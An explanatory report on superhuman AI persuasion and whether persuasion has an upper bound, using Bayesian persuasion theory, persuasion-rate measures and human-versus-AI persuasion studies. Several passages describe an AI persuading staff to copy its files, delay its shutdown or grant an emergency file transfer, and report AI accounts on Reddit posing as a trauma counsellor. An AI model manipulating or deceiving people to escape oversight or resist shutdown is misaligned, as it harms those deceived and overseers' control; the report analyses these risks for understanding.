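# Superhuman Persuasion and Whether Persuasion Has an Upper Bound

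## What is claimed about AI persuasion, and the terms needed to judge it

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to outdo the best human persuaders at changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. In a much-quoted post on 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that some very strange outcomes might follow, but did not elaborate on them (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

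The post predicts that AI will become more persuasive than people, and that this will happen before it surpasses them in general intelligence. The prediction about timing is a separate question, but the first prediction seems right, at least for conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. Neither prediction implies anything about an upper limit, because a system could be slightly more persuasive than every human and still barely change most listeners' views.

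The prediction matters because persuasion can substitute for other kinds of power. A computer program has no body and, unless someone gives it an account, no money, but it could use text alone to persuade an employee to copy a file, a donor to send funds or an official to delay a shutdown. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes both the danger to elections and the danger that an AI could get humans to act for it before it can act for itself. Tadepalli doubts that the laboratory results carry over to the world, but reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected super-persuasive systems to overwhelm a great many people, possibly including himself.

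In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives its uses as escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI that beat each human persuader one at a time would not yet qualify. He also allowed for a different order from Altman's, in which an AI is first good at AI research and then uses that skill to build its social skills.

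Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is far more sceptical. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself", because words don't work that way. Wiblin agreed, and had already granted that there are limits to how much anyone can manipulate people, though he was uncertain where they lie. Caplan doubts an AI's ability rather than its motive. Replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, Caplan (2016) accepted that an AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as making paperclips, would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, but he rejected the idea that AIs would gain capability very rapidly.

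Caplan takes a different view of long exposure than of a ten-word message. In the same interview, he said that a psychologically normal person who listens to a very biased news source for a long time will find it very hard not to pick up the bias, even knowing it is there. His denial therefore covers brief messages and drastic acts. It leaves open how months of conversation might affect someone's opinions, and it is compatible with Altman's prediction, which requires only that AI be more persuasive than people.

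In October 2025, Altman described another danger to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said he thinks a lot about one model talking with the whole world, learning from it, and subtly convincing everyone of something without any intention to do so. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

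### Why the ceiling might be high, and why it might be low

A ceiling on persuasion is a limit on how far any persuader, however able, could change a listener's mind. Some ceiling trivially exists, because nobody can be more than 100% sure of anything. The dispute is over whether the limit is low enough to protect people.

One reason to expect no useful ceiling is that persuasion is easy to train. A developer can pay people to talk with a system, ask them afterwards what they believe, and adjust the system towards whatever worked. This can give the system more practice than any human persuader gets in a lifetime. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, calculates that $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour.

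Human persuaders are also limited by time. A canvasser has a few minutes on a doorstep, while a friend or spouse has years and probably much more influence. An AI companion or assistant could have that kind of long-term contact with millions of people at once. According to the essay, it would only need to win the listener's trust as a source of advice and have the listener come back before the effect wore off, rather than convince anyone permanently in one sitting.

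The essay's third reason is more speculative. Brain damage and drugs can leave people certain of plainly false things, such as that they themselves do not exist, so human minds can be certain of something despite overwhelming evidence against it. The essay concedes that producing a belief of the persuader's choice this way seems much harder.

The first reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived among others who stood to gain by manipulating them, and those who were too easily manipulated would have lost out. Natural selection should therefore have left few easy tricks for a new persuader to find.

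Deliberate attempts at persuasion also seem to have had little effect. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, had little success, although the agency may not have run it very carefully, according to the essay. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one major party to the other between 2011 and 2017.

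Two more limits come from the situation and would apply however skilled the persuader is. Honest argument can draw only on the evidence that exists. And listeners who know that the persuader wants something can discount their claims or walk away. Tadepalli's subtitle makes this last point: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

Some people expect something in between. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive whom Lee interviewed in 2023, expected AI to get very good at learning which content persuades, how often to show it and when, much as digital advertising already does. He did not think it would uncover a subliminal code that turns people into zombies.

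### Persuasion, force, payment and manipulation

People who argue about "superpersuasion" can mean different things by it. Some include blackmail, bribery, hypnosis and drugs, while others mean only talk. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as a loose family of abilities for getting people to do what one wants by shifting their beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity. This includes deception, relationship-building and even the discovery of new religions.

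The definition used from here on is a little tighter. *Persuasion* is changing beliefs, attitudes or choices by communication. It includes both argument and manipulation, but not force or payment. The *persuader* is the one who tries to change a mind, and the *listener* is the one whose mind the persuader tries to change. (In Altman's accidental case nobody is trying. The effect on the listener could be the same, but the formal models in later sections assume a persuader with a goal.)

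Persuasion changes only what a person believes, unlike payment or force. Suppose a roofer wants a homeowner to replace a roof. Offering cash for signing the contract is payment, because it changes what the homeowner will get. Threatening to smash the windows is force if the roofer could do it, even though the threat consists of words. Showing the homeowner a damp reading is persuasion. An empty threat or a promise the roofer cannot keep is also persuasion, because it works entirely through a false belief. Until an AI system with no body and no money acquires some means of its own, all its threats and bribes are empty, so they count as persuasion.

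*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving the listener or bypassing the listener's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, but this definition is enough to classify the cases here. A roofer deceives a homeowner by secretly wetting the ceiling and then pointing to the stain, and bypasses the homeowner's reasoning by demanding a signature within five minutes, which leaves no time to think. True statements can also deceive. Caplan complains that journalists report every plane crash, mostly accurately, and leave their audience with the false idea that flying is dangerous.

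The phrase *superhuman persuasion* has a definite meaning only once someone has stated the task, the listeners, the resources and the measure of success. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an example of how to define a strong persuasive ability. A person is warned that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them and can show them fake videos, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources of information for the next few days.

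### Measuring a change of mind

To say how far a persuader can move a listener, we need a measure of belief. The *prior* is how likely the listener thinks a claim before hearing the persuader, and the *posterior* is how likely the listener thinks it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

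Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, connects the three. It is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to (1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The formal sections use the running example of a listener who thinks a claim is 30% likely and will act on it only at 50% or more. Here the listener is the homeowner, the claim is that the roof is failing, and the act is replacing it. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The roofer takes a reading that shows damp. Suppose 60% of failing roofs and 20% of sound ones give such a reading. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7, and the posterior probability is 9/16, or about 56%. That is above 50%, so the homeowner replaces the roof.

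With a weaker reading, one only twice as likely under a failing roof, the odds would have come to 6 to 7, which is about 46%. The homeowner's belief would have moved by 16 percentage points and the old roof would have stayed where it was. To tip this listener the roofer needs a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3, or about 2.3. The requirement depends heavily on where the listener starts:

| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
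|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9 to 11 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 |

A modest argument can change what people do if it reaches those who are already close to acting. Caplan, for example, told Wiblin that, judging by polls of his Twitter followers, his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded some hundreds of people to have children. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, said there was a 10% or 20% chance that the book had made the difference for him. He had already half agreed with it, and the decision had been a close call.

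The damp reading had a likelihood ratio of 3 because the roofer took it honestly and would have reported a dry reading too. If the roofer would have announced a damp reading whatever the state of the roof, the announcement is equally likely either way and its likelihood ratio is 1. A homeowner who understands this keeps their estimate at 30%.

The 50% threshold also comes from somewhere. Say that replacing a failing roof saves the homeowner an amount G, and that replacing a sound one wastes an amount L. If p is the probability that the roof is failing, replacing it is worthwhile on average when p × G is at least (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

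p ≥ L / (G + L)

When G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the roofer convinces the homeowner that a leak would do twice the damage, so that G is twice L, the threshold falls to one third, and a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 is enough to move the homeowner from 30% to above it. A persuader who cannot change what a listener believes can therefore try to change how much the listener thinks is at stake. Caplan's ten words are close to the worst case for a persuader in both respects, because a listener with no wish to die starts far below the threshold and stands to lose everything by crossing it.

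Few people think in numbers like these, and a message that works through fear or affection may persuade them without any reasoning that resembles Bayes' rule. The rule still gives a baseline because it shows how much the evidence alone should change a listener's beliefs. Any change beyond that needs another explanation.

To judge the claims about AI, we first need to settle whom "superhuman" compares it with. We then ask how far a persuader can move a listener who reasons correctly, how much of that influence remains when the listener has no reason to trust the persuader, and how well real people detect lies. We also ask how much argument from evidence can achieve and how far a persuader can exploit cognitive biases. We check the answers against the history of brainwashing, hypnosis, mind-control programmes, demagogues and propaganda, and against experiments that compare AI persuaders with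 human ones. Finally, we ask whether persuasiveness is one ability or many, whether training on human approval makes it develop early, and what all the evidence implies about a ceiling.

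## Fixing what "superhuman" is compared with

Two recent judgements of AI persuasion appear to conflict but could both be right. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in single laboratory conversations. Linch considers every kind of social influence, gives more weight to what AI persuasion has visibly done in the world, and guesses that present systems fall somewhere between the median human and the median professional.

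Judgements like these can be compared only if they use the same human baseline, outcome, listeners and resources. The political scientist Druckman finds that research on persuasion is fragmented and has produced few general findings. He organises it in a similar way, by actors, treatments, outcomes and settings.

Calling an AI superhuman at selling roofs could mean that it outdoes the homeowner's neighbour, the average roofing salesperson, the best one in the country, or the whole industry working together. Success could mean that the homeowner says the roof is failing, signs the contract, or still wants the new roof a month later. The choice of listeners matters just as much, because a mediocre persuader whose homeowners start out 45% likely to buy can easily outsell a brilliant one whose homeowners start at 1%.

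Resources include time, words, identity, money and the number of attempts. Linch reports that when Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite debaters and held the AI to the debaters' number of words per message, they performed about equally. Identity matters because a request that works when a mother makes it can fail when a machine does. A user can close the laptop when tired of a chatbot, but a son who forgets Mother's Day will have to face his mother.

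The number of attempts can matter more than skill. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on how an AI might gain political power, suggests that an AI could back many human proxies and put more effort into those who make progress. If each proxy has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the attempts might not be independent. A friend of the essay's author objected that society notices exploits and pushes back, which would make later attempts harder.

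### Levels of ability

People who argue about "superpersuasion" may have any of at least five levels of ability in mind:

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesperson |
| Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesperson at the local car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get listeners to devote their lives to a new cause |
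| Hypnotic | Go far beyond any human, either by tailoring messages to huge numbers of people or by means nobody understands |
| Arbitrary control | Make a listener do anything the human body is capable of |

The ordinary human level is the easiest to test. A dealership could randomly assign customers to its best salesperson or to an AI and count the cars each sells. The dealership would have to decide whether the salesperson may offer a test drive, since much everyday persuasion is giving people something they want. The charismatic level can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a revolution with a different leader.

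The hypnotic level combines two different abilities. Tailoring messages to millions of people is well defined, since an observer can count how many change their minds. An AI with access to all those people could do it with no more talent than a car salesperson. Further personalisation might stop helping once the persuader has sorted everyone into a hundred or so types. Making people do things they "would never normally do" is much vaguer. People sometimes act out of character when nobody is persuading them, so testers would need to know how often that happens.

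Arbitrary control is an extreme but clear claim. An experimenter could test it by naming a movement in advance, playing the listener a sound, and seeing whether the movement follows. The argument that such control could be possible starts from the fact that for any given action, some brain state would produce it. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by making particular neurons sensitive to light and shining a light on the exposed brain. Researchers who know the internal weights of an artificial neural network can also construct innocent-looking inputs that produce a response of their choice.

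Both examples depend on access that a persuader lacks. With only text or sound, they would have to infer the state of someone's brain from conversation, and even then the person's behaviour might be as hard to steer as the weather. In his remark about ten words, Caplan denies that persuasion near this top level is possible.

Linch's article, published by the research group Forethought, ranks persuaders in four tiers that Linch calls crude: the median human, the median professional at the task in question, the human peak, and "genuinely superhuman persuasion". The professional tier is the best defined because it specifies both a population and a task. The peak tier refers to different people for different tasks, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy and Donald Trump for television, so an AI could be more persuasive than Trump on television but less persuasive than Kissinger in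 diplomacy. The superhuman tier requires an AI to be meaningfully better in several important dimensions, but without a list of those dimensions, two people could agree on every result and still disagree about whether an AI had reached it.

### How the measure changes the answer

Studies of persuasion use so many different outcomes that their results are hard to compare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of mostly field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, convert them where possible into a *persuasion rate*. This is the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces. As a percentage:

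f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message. y0 is the share who would do it with no message at all. Suppose everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group hears a message, and 54% of the treatment group agree with its claim, compared with 40% of the control group. The message raises agreement by 14 percentage points. Without it, 60% of people would not have agreed, so the persuasion rate is 14/60, or about 23%.

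Adjusting for exposure can make a large difference. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point. But if 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. They warn that this rate is an average and will vary with the quality of the message, the persuader's incentives and the listeners' priors.

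*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates it. This can happen when the people who hear the message are less likely to have agreed already than those who don't hear it. Suppose a message reaches half the population, and 20% of that half already agreed, compared with 60% of the other half. Overall, 60% of the population was unconvinced. If agreement among the people who hear the message rises by 28 points, overall agreement rises by 14, and the formula gives 14/(0.5 × 60), or 47%. But 80% of the people who heard the message were unconvinced beforehand, so the true rate among them is 28/80, or 35%.

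Backlash causes the opposite error. If a message wins over 20 people in every 100 but loses 6 who had already agreed, the net gain is also 14. The formula still gives 23%, although the message convinced 20 of the 60 people who had not already agreed, or 33%.

The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months:

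| Customers | Share buying, 12 catalogues | Share buying, 17 catalogues | Gain in points | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent buyers | 33.9% | 36.7% | 2.8 | 4.2% |
| Frequent buyers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 2.3 | 6.9% |

The extra catalogues had a larger effect in percentage points on infrequent buyers, but a higher persuasion rate among frequent buyers, since fewer of them were left to persuade.

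If two persuaders face the same listeners with the same exposure, these two measures always rank them the same way, but other measures may not. The listeners in the earlier example start at 30% and act at 50%. Persuader A raises all of them to 45%, and nobody acts. Persuader B raises a quarter of them to 60% and doesn't move the rest. A shifts average belief by 15 points and B by only 7.5, but only B changes what anyone does. Measures of donations can also give different rankings. In the fundraising contest that the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes, the AI beat professional canvassers on both the share of people who gave and the average gift among givers, but another persuader could win on one and lose on the other.

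A scale with a maximum also creates an artificial ceiling. If listeners average 70 on a 0 to 100 agreement scale before a conversation, no persuader can raise the average by more than 30 points. Scores near the top can also hide large differences. Moving a belief from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one point, but it raises the odds from 99:1 to 9,999:1. That could matter a great deal if the listener is an engineer who will switch off an alarm only when 99.9% sure it is false. The fundraising contest had a similar limit because it measured donations out of a £1 bonus.

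### Whether persuasion leaves room for skill

An AI can be far better than people at a task only if the task leaves room to improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe leaves none because, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Medicine and law leave more room, while in chess and mathematics a tiny group of people dominate everybody else.

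Some sceptics argue that persuasion has a fairly low skill ceiling. They say tasks with high ceilings are rare and tend to have clear rules, an objective score and little noise. In persuasion, people's reactions vary with mood and circumstance, and people resist when they sense hostile intent. The sceptics argue that beyond a fairly low level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. Apparent political genius may likewise be a matter of having the right personality at the right moment.

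This argument confuses the noise in a single outcome with the limit on average performance. If one persuader convinces 23% of unconvinced listeners and another convinces 26%, we can learn almost nothing from a single conversation about who is better. But if each spoke to a million such listeners, the better one would convince about 30,000 more. Noise makes skill hard to detect and hard to learn, but a persuader can overcome both problems with enough conversations.

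Another reply is that the argument holds for mass persuasion but not for persuading individuals. A speech to millions has to suit all of them at once, so there may be little room to improve it. A private conversation can draw on everything the listener has written online and exploit inconsistencies in what they want. A politician who spent fifteen minutes with each voter, bringing up things the voter already believed, would probably gain votes that no speech could win.

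Human persuaders also differ in whom they can persuade. A salesperson or cult leader who fails with most people may still succeed with a few, and a system that learned from many such persuaders could use whichever approach suited the listener. The gain would depend on how much the groups they persuade overlap. Ten persuaders who each win over 5% of people could together win over 50% if they each persuade different people, but only 5% if they all persuade the same ones.

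Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks people may already be at the ceiling in tasks such as writing. He told EFF, the digital-rights group, that there won't be a "magic piece of text" that persuades you of something you never wanted to believe. He and Sayash Kapoor have argued that many tasks have some error that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people already perform close to that limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that such limits may apply only to humans. People levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, and the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%.

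The comparison with proteins only partly supports those who expect a high ceiling, because people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious of the person studying them. The contests between AI and expert persuaders are more direct evidence that human persuaders have not reached the limit, at least in conversation. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the debaters had coaching and both sides wrote equally long messages. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines beat people where speed matters, so an advantage that came from writing more in the same time would fit their view.

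### Whether bribes, threats and trades count

Within the rules, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw. Arbital notes that the player could still win by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. The options *Real is rich* gives for chess include bribing the opponent and swapping pieces while the opponent looks away. The ceiling therefore depends on which moves are allowed, and for persuasion the disputed moves are bribery, blackmail and trade.

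People who count only talk as persuasion often think superpersuasion is impossible, while those who also count bribes and blackmail tend to think it is obviously possible. This report follows DellaVigna and Gentzkow in excluding payment and coercion from persuasion.

An experiment from June 2025 shows why the distinction matters. A newsletter writer for Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, opened a market, promised to try hard to settle it as NO, and invited users to change the writer's mind by almost any means short of crime. Pictures of cats and threats of bad ratings did not work. One user, Tony, wrote every day with help from AI, met the writer in person, and turned out to have a side bet with his son. On the last day, several users pledged large donations to charity. The writer had privately given the users about a 20% chance at the start, but settled the market as YES.

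The pledges, which totaled about $4,000, were payment because they changed what would happen if the writer gave in. Tony's story about his son was persuasion. The result reflects both, and one critic objected that an experiment teaches little about persuasion if $4,000 can buy its outcome. The writer agreed that a test of AI would mean little if it depended on how much money the AI had.

Even a bribe requires some persuasion, because the listener has to believe that the money will arrive. Let B be the size of the bribe, C what the favour costs the listener, and q the probability, in the listener's eyes, that the briber will pay. The listener accepts if:

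q × B > C

Money determines the size of the bribe, B, while talk can raise q or make C seem smaller. With a $4,000 bribe, raising q from 50% to 90% is worth as much to the briber as raising the bribe to $7,200. A fair contest would therefore give the AI and the human the same budget and compare what they achieve with it. In blackmail, similarly, the damaging secret is a resource, and talk makes the threat to reveal it believable. In a trade, supplying the goods is payment, but pointing out a good deal that the listener had overlooked is persuasion.

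Anyone guarding a secure system should plan for bribes and threats, whether or not they count as persuasion. But an AI that succeeds only because its operator gave it more money has not shown superhuman persuasion.

### Unfair comparisons

An AI is superhuman at persuasion only if it beats the best human persuaders, though people often use the term for an AI that beats average people. Nobody would call a chess program superhuman for beating randomly chosen adults. Even a very high percentile is not enough. In a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of users, according to Linch, so about one user in fifty still did at least as well. The AI accounts also claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which gave them a means of persuasion that honest users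 lacked.

Another mistake is to compare one side's best case with the other side's average. Suppose an AI and a group of human persuaders are equally good, and every measurement of either varies randomly around a 10-point shift with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer who tries 100 prompts and reports only the highest score will get about 17.5 points, and the AI will seem to beat the human average by 7.5 points. Testing that prompt again on new listeners would expose the error.

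Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they compare an ordinary chatbot reply with a famous leader's greatest speech, given to a crowd of supporters. The choice of listeners can also skew the comparison. The few people who have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots are probably among the most susceptible, so their cases are weak evidence of how far the same conversations would move a typical user.

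## The limit for a listener who reasons correctly

A contest between persuaders can show who is better, but not how much more persuasive than the winner someone could be. To find an upper limit, we have to assume something about the listener, and the simplest assumption is that the listener makes no mistakes. Any persuasion beyond the limit for such a listener must depend on something else, such as errors in reasoning.

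A *Bayesian listener* updates by the rules of probability and understands how the persuader chooses what to say. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader who controls what even this listener can find out can often change what the listener does, and it showed exactly how large this influence can be.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. She and the prosecutor both start out thinking it is 30% likely. These numbers are the same as in the homeowner example.

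The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor is bound in advance to report the result, whatever it is. This binding promise is called *commitment*. American law comes fairly close to imposing it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Prosecutors will disclose the unfavourable evidence anyway, because it helps their case.

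Suppose 100 such defendants come to court, 30 of them guilty. The prosecutor's results depend on the design:

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Clears 40 of the 70 innocent people and nobody else | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The third investigation is the best the prosecutor can do. It gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. The likelihood ratio of that result is 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7/3, the same ratio the roofer needed to persuade the homeowner.

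The judge knows that 70% of the defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She still convicts 60% of the defendants, because half of the people with a "guilty" result are guilty and she can't tell which half. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

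The prosecutor's frankness about the 40 cleared defendants makes the other 60 results believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car is wrong for them, which makes other buyers trust his recommendation more.

### Why the ceiling is 60%

The proof depends on the rule that a Bayesian listener's possible beliefs after an investigation, weighted by how likely each one is beforehand, average to the listener's prior. In the best investigation, the judge ends up at 50% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, which averages to the judge's prior of 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%).

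The rule holds for any investigation. For two results, g and i:

P(g) × P(guilty given g) + P(i) × P(guilty given i) = P(guilty and g) + P(guilty and i) = P(guilty)

More results only add terms to the sum. Intuitively, someone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow, on average, already has a reason to be more convinced today.

Now let p be the listener's prior, t the threshold for acting, and q the chance that the listener ends up at t or above. Those beliefs contribute at least q × t to the average, and the remaining beliefs can't contribute less than zero. The average is p, so:

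p ≥ q × t, and therefore q ≤ p/t

For the judge, this gives 30/50, or 60%. The persuader reaches the ceiling only by wasting nothing. Every listener who acts must be exactly at the threshold, and every listener who doesn't act must be certain that the claim is false. (If p is already at or above t, the listener acts without any persuasion.)

The bound p/t averages over true and false claims. A persuader with a false claim faces a lower one. To tip the listener, a result needs a likelihood ratio of at least K, the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. Even if a true claim always produced such a result, a false one could do so with a probability of at most 1/K:

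chance of action on a false claim ≤ p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)]

| Prior | Threshold | Ceiling on action, p/t | Ceiling if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

These figures give some support to both sides of the dispute over whether persuasion has a ceiling. A listener who is already nearly persuaded has little protection, even against false claims. But a guard who thinks it 1% likely that an AI system needs an emergency transfer of its files, and who wants to be 90% sure before making the transfer, will agree to at most about one in 90 such requests.

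The bound applies to each listener separately, so a persuader with many listeners has a better chance of persuading at least one. If fifty such guards each judge a different, unrelated claim, the chance that at least one acts can reach 1 − (1 − 1/90)^50, or about 43%. If they all judge the same claim but hear separate messages, it can reach only about 6.6%, because the claim is 99% likely to be false, and each guard is very hard to fool when it is.

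### The general solution

Many persuaders want something other than a yes or no, such as the largest possible donation. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the listener's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows what the persuader gets at that belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 up to a belief of 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there.

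An investigation splits the prior into two or more possible beliefs. If there are two, a straight line connects the points on the graph at those beliefs, and the line's height at the prior is the persuader's average payoff. With a prior of 0.3, a fully revealing investigation splits the judge's belief into 0 and 1, which gives a line with a height of 0.3 at the prior. A split into 0 and 0.5 gives a steeper line, with a height of 0.6 at the prior.

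A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph shows the best possible split. For the prosecutor, the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then runs flat. Mathematicians call it the concave envelope. Its height at the prior is the most any investigation can achieve, and the gap there between the string and the graph is what the persuader gains by persuading.

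The persuader does best by revealing everything if the graph curves upwards throughout, like a bowl, and by revealing nothing if it curves downwards throughout, like a dome. If the graph is a straight line, no investigation changes the persuader's expected payoff, so a persuader whose pay is proportional to the listener's belief can't expect to gain anything from a Bayesian listener. The prosecutor gains only because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the judge's belief in guilt reaches a threshold.

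The method predates its use in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces it to the 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired game theorists who worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the American arsenal to the Russians. Two of them, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, solved a problem mathematically similar to Bayesian persuasion. The wider field, now called information design, covers any case in which someone influences others by choosing what they can learn, such as a school giving only coarse grades to help its weaker students find jobs. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) presents it as a common framework for Bayesian persuasion and other work on communication in games.

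### Why skill and longer conversations don't raise the limit

Below the ceiling, a more skilful persuader can do better than a less skilful one. A roofer who relies on the damp meter will sell to 32% of homeowners (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%), while one who could design the ideal test would sell to 60%. No test can raise the share above 60%, because the proof holds however the persuader produces the evidence.

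Using more than two different messages doesn't help either when the listener has only two possible actions. If several messages would lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor could replace them all with a single recommendation to convict and get the same verdicts.

A long conversation is a series of investigations, and the averaging rule applies at every step. Suppose the first day of a trial leaves the judge either 40% or 20% sure of guilt, with equal probability. The prosecutor's maximum chance of conviction is then 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, which averages to 60%, as before. Adapting to each reply doesn't raise this maximum either, because the original design could have included a response to every possible reply.

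Kamenica describes a result by Kolotilin and colleagues about rational listeners who have private information about their own preferences. A persuader gains no advantage by first asking these listeners about their preferences and then tailoring the evidence to their answers, because the listeners take into account how the persuader will use them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader with full commitment does at least as well as they would under any other form of communication with the same listener, even if they were free to lie. Commitment is realistic in some settings, such as a registered drug trial or a public taste test. In other settings the bound still holds, but it may be far above what anyone can achieve.

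Time does matter if the facts change or if early choices affect later ones. Kamenica describes a model by Ely and Szydlowski in which an employee works towards a promotion without knowing how much effort it requires. Once she has done some of the work, new information can persuade her to continue, and she may end up doing more than she would have agreed to at the start. She makes no error, because only the remaining effort matters to each decision to continue. Someone who talks to a listener for months could use the same method by asking for a series of small steps. The averaging rule still holds for the listener's beliefs, but p/t is the limit only for a single decision.

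The listener can also lower the limit by gathering evidence of her own. After a "guilty" result, the judge is exactly at her threshold for convicting, so even a little independent evidence would be useful. If the prosecutor expects her to check, he has to leave some margin for what she might find, and he will get fewer convictions.

### Several persuaders

A rival can provide that independent evidence. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the model to several persuaders who choose their investigations at the same time. Each persuader can add to what the listener learns but cannot remove what the others reveal.

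Suppose a defence lawyer, who wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction, can also commission any investigation. When the prosecutor's result leaves the judge at 50%, the judge will convict, so the defence loses nothing by ordering a further test that either clears the defendant or raises the probability of guilt. The same is true at any belief between 50% and 100%. Between 0% and 50%, the judge will acquit, so the prosecutor loses nothing by testing further. Neither side wants another test only when the judge is certain of guilt or innocence, so the judge learns the truth and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%.

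In their general result, more competition among persuaders never makes the outcome less informative, provided that each persuader can choose any investigation and doesn't randomise between investigations. The persuaders don't have to be direct opponents. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), several similar persuaders compete for one listener's business by revealing the quality of their proposals. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many rivals, each reveals everything.

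Competition does not always make sellers reveal more, though. Kamenica describes a model by Board and Lu in which a buyer visits sellers of the same product one at a time, at some cost per visit. If each seller can see what the buyer already believes, perhaps through browser cookies, and can match what other sellers reveal, every seller gives the same evidence that a monopolist would, so the buyer gains nothing from shopping around.

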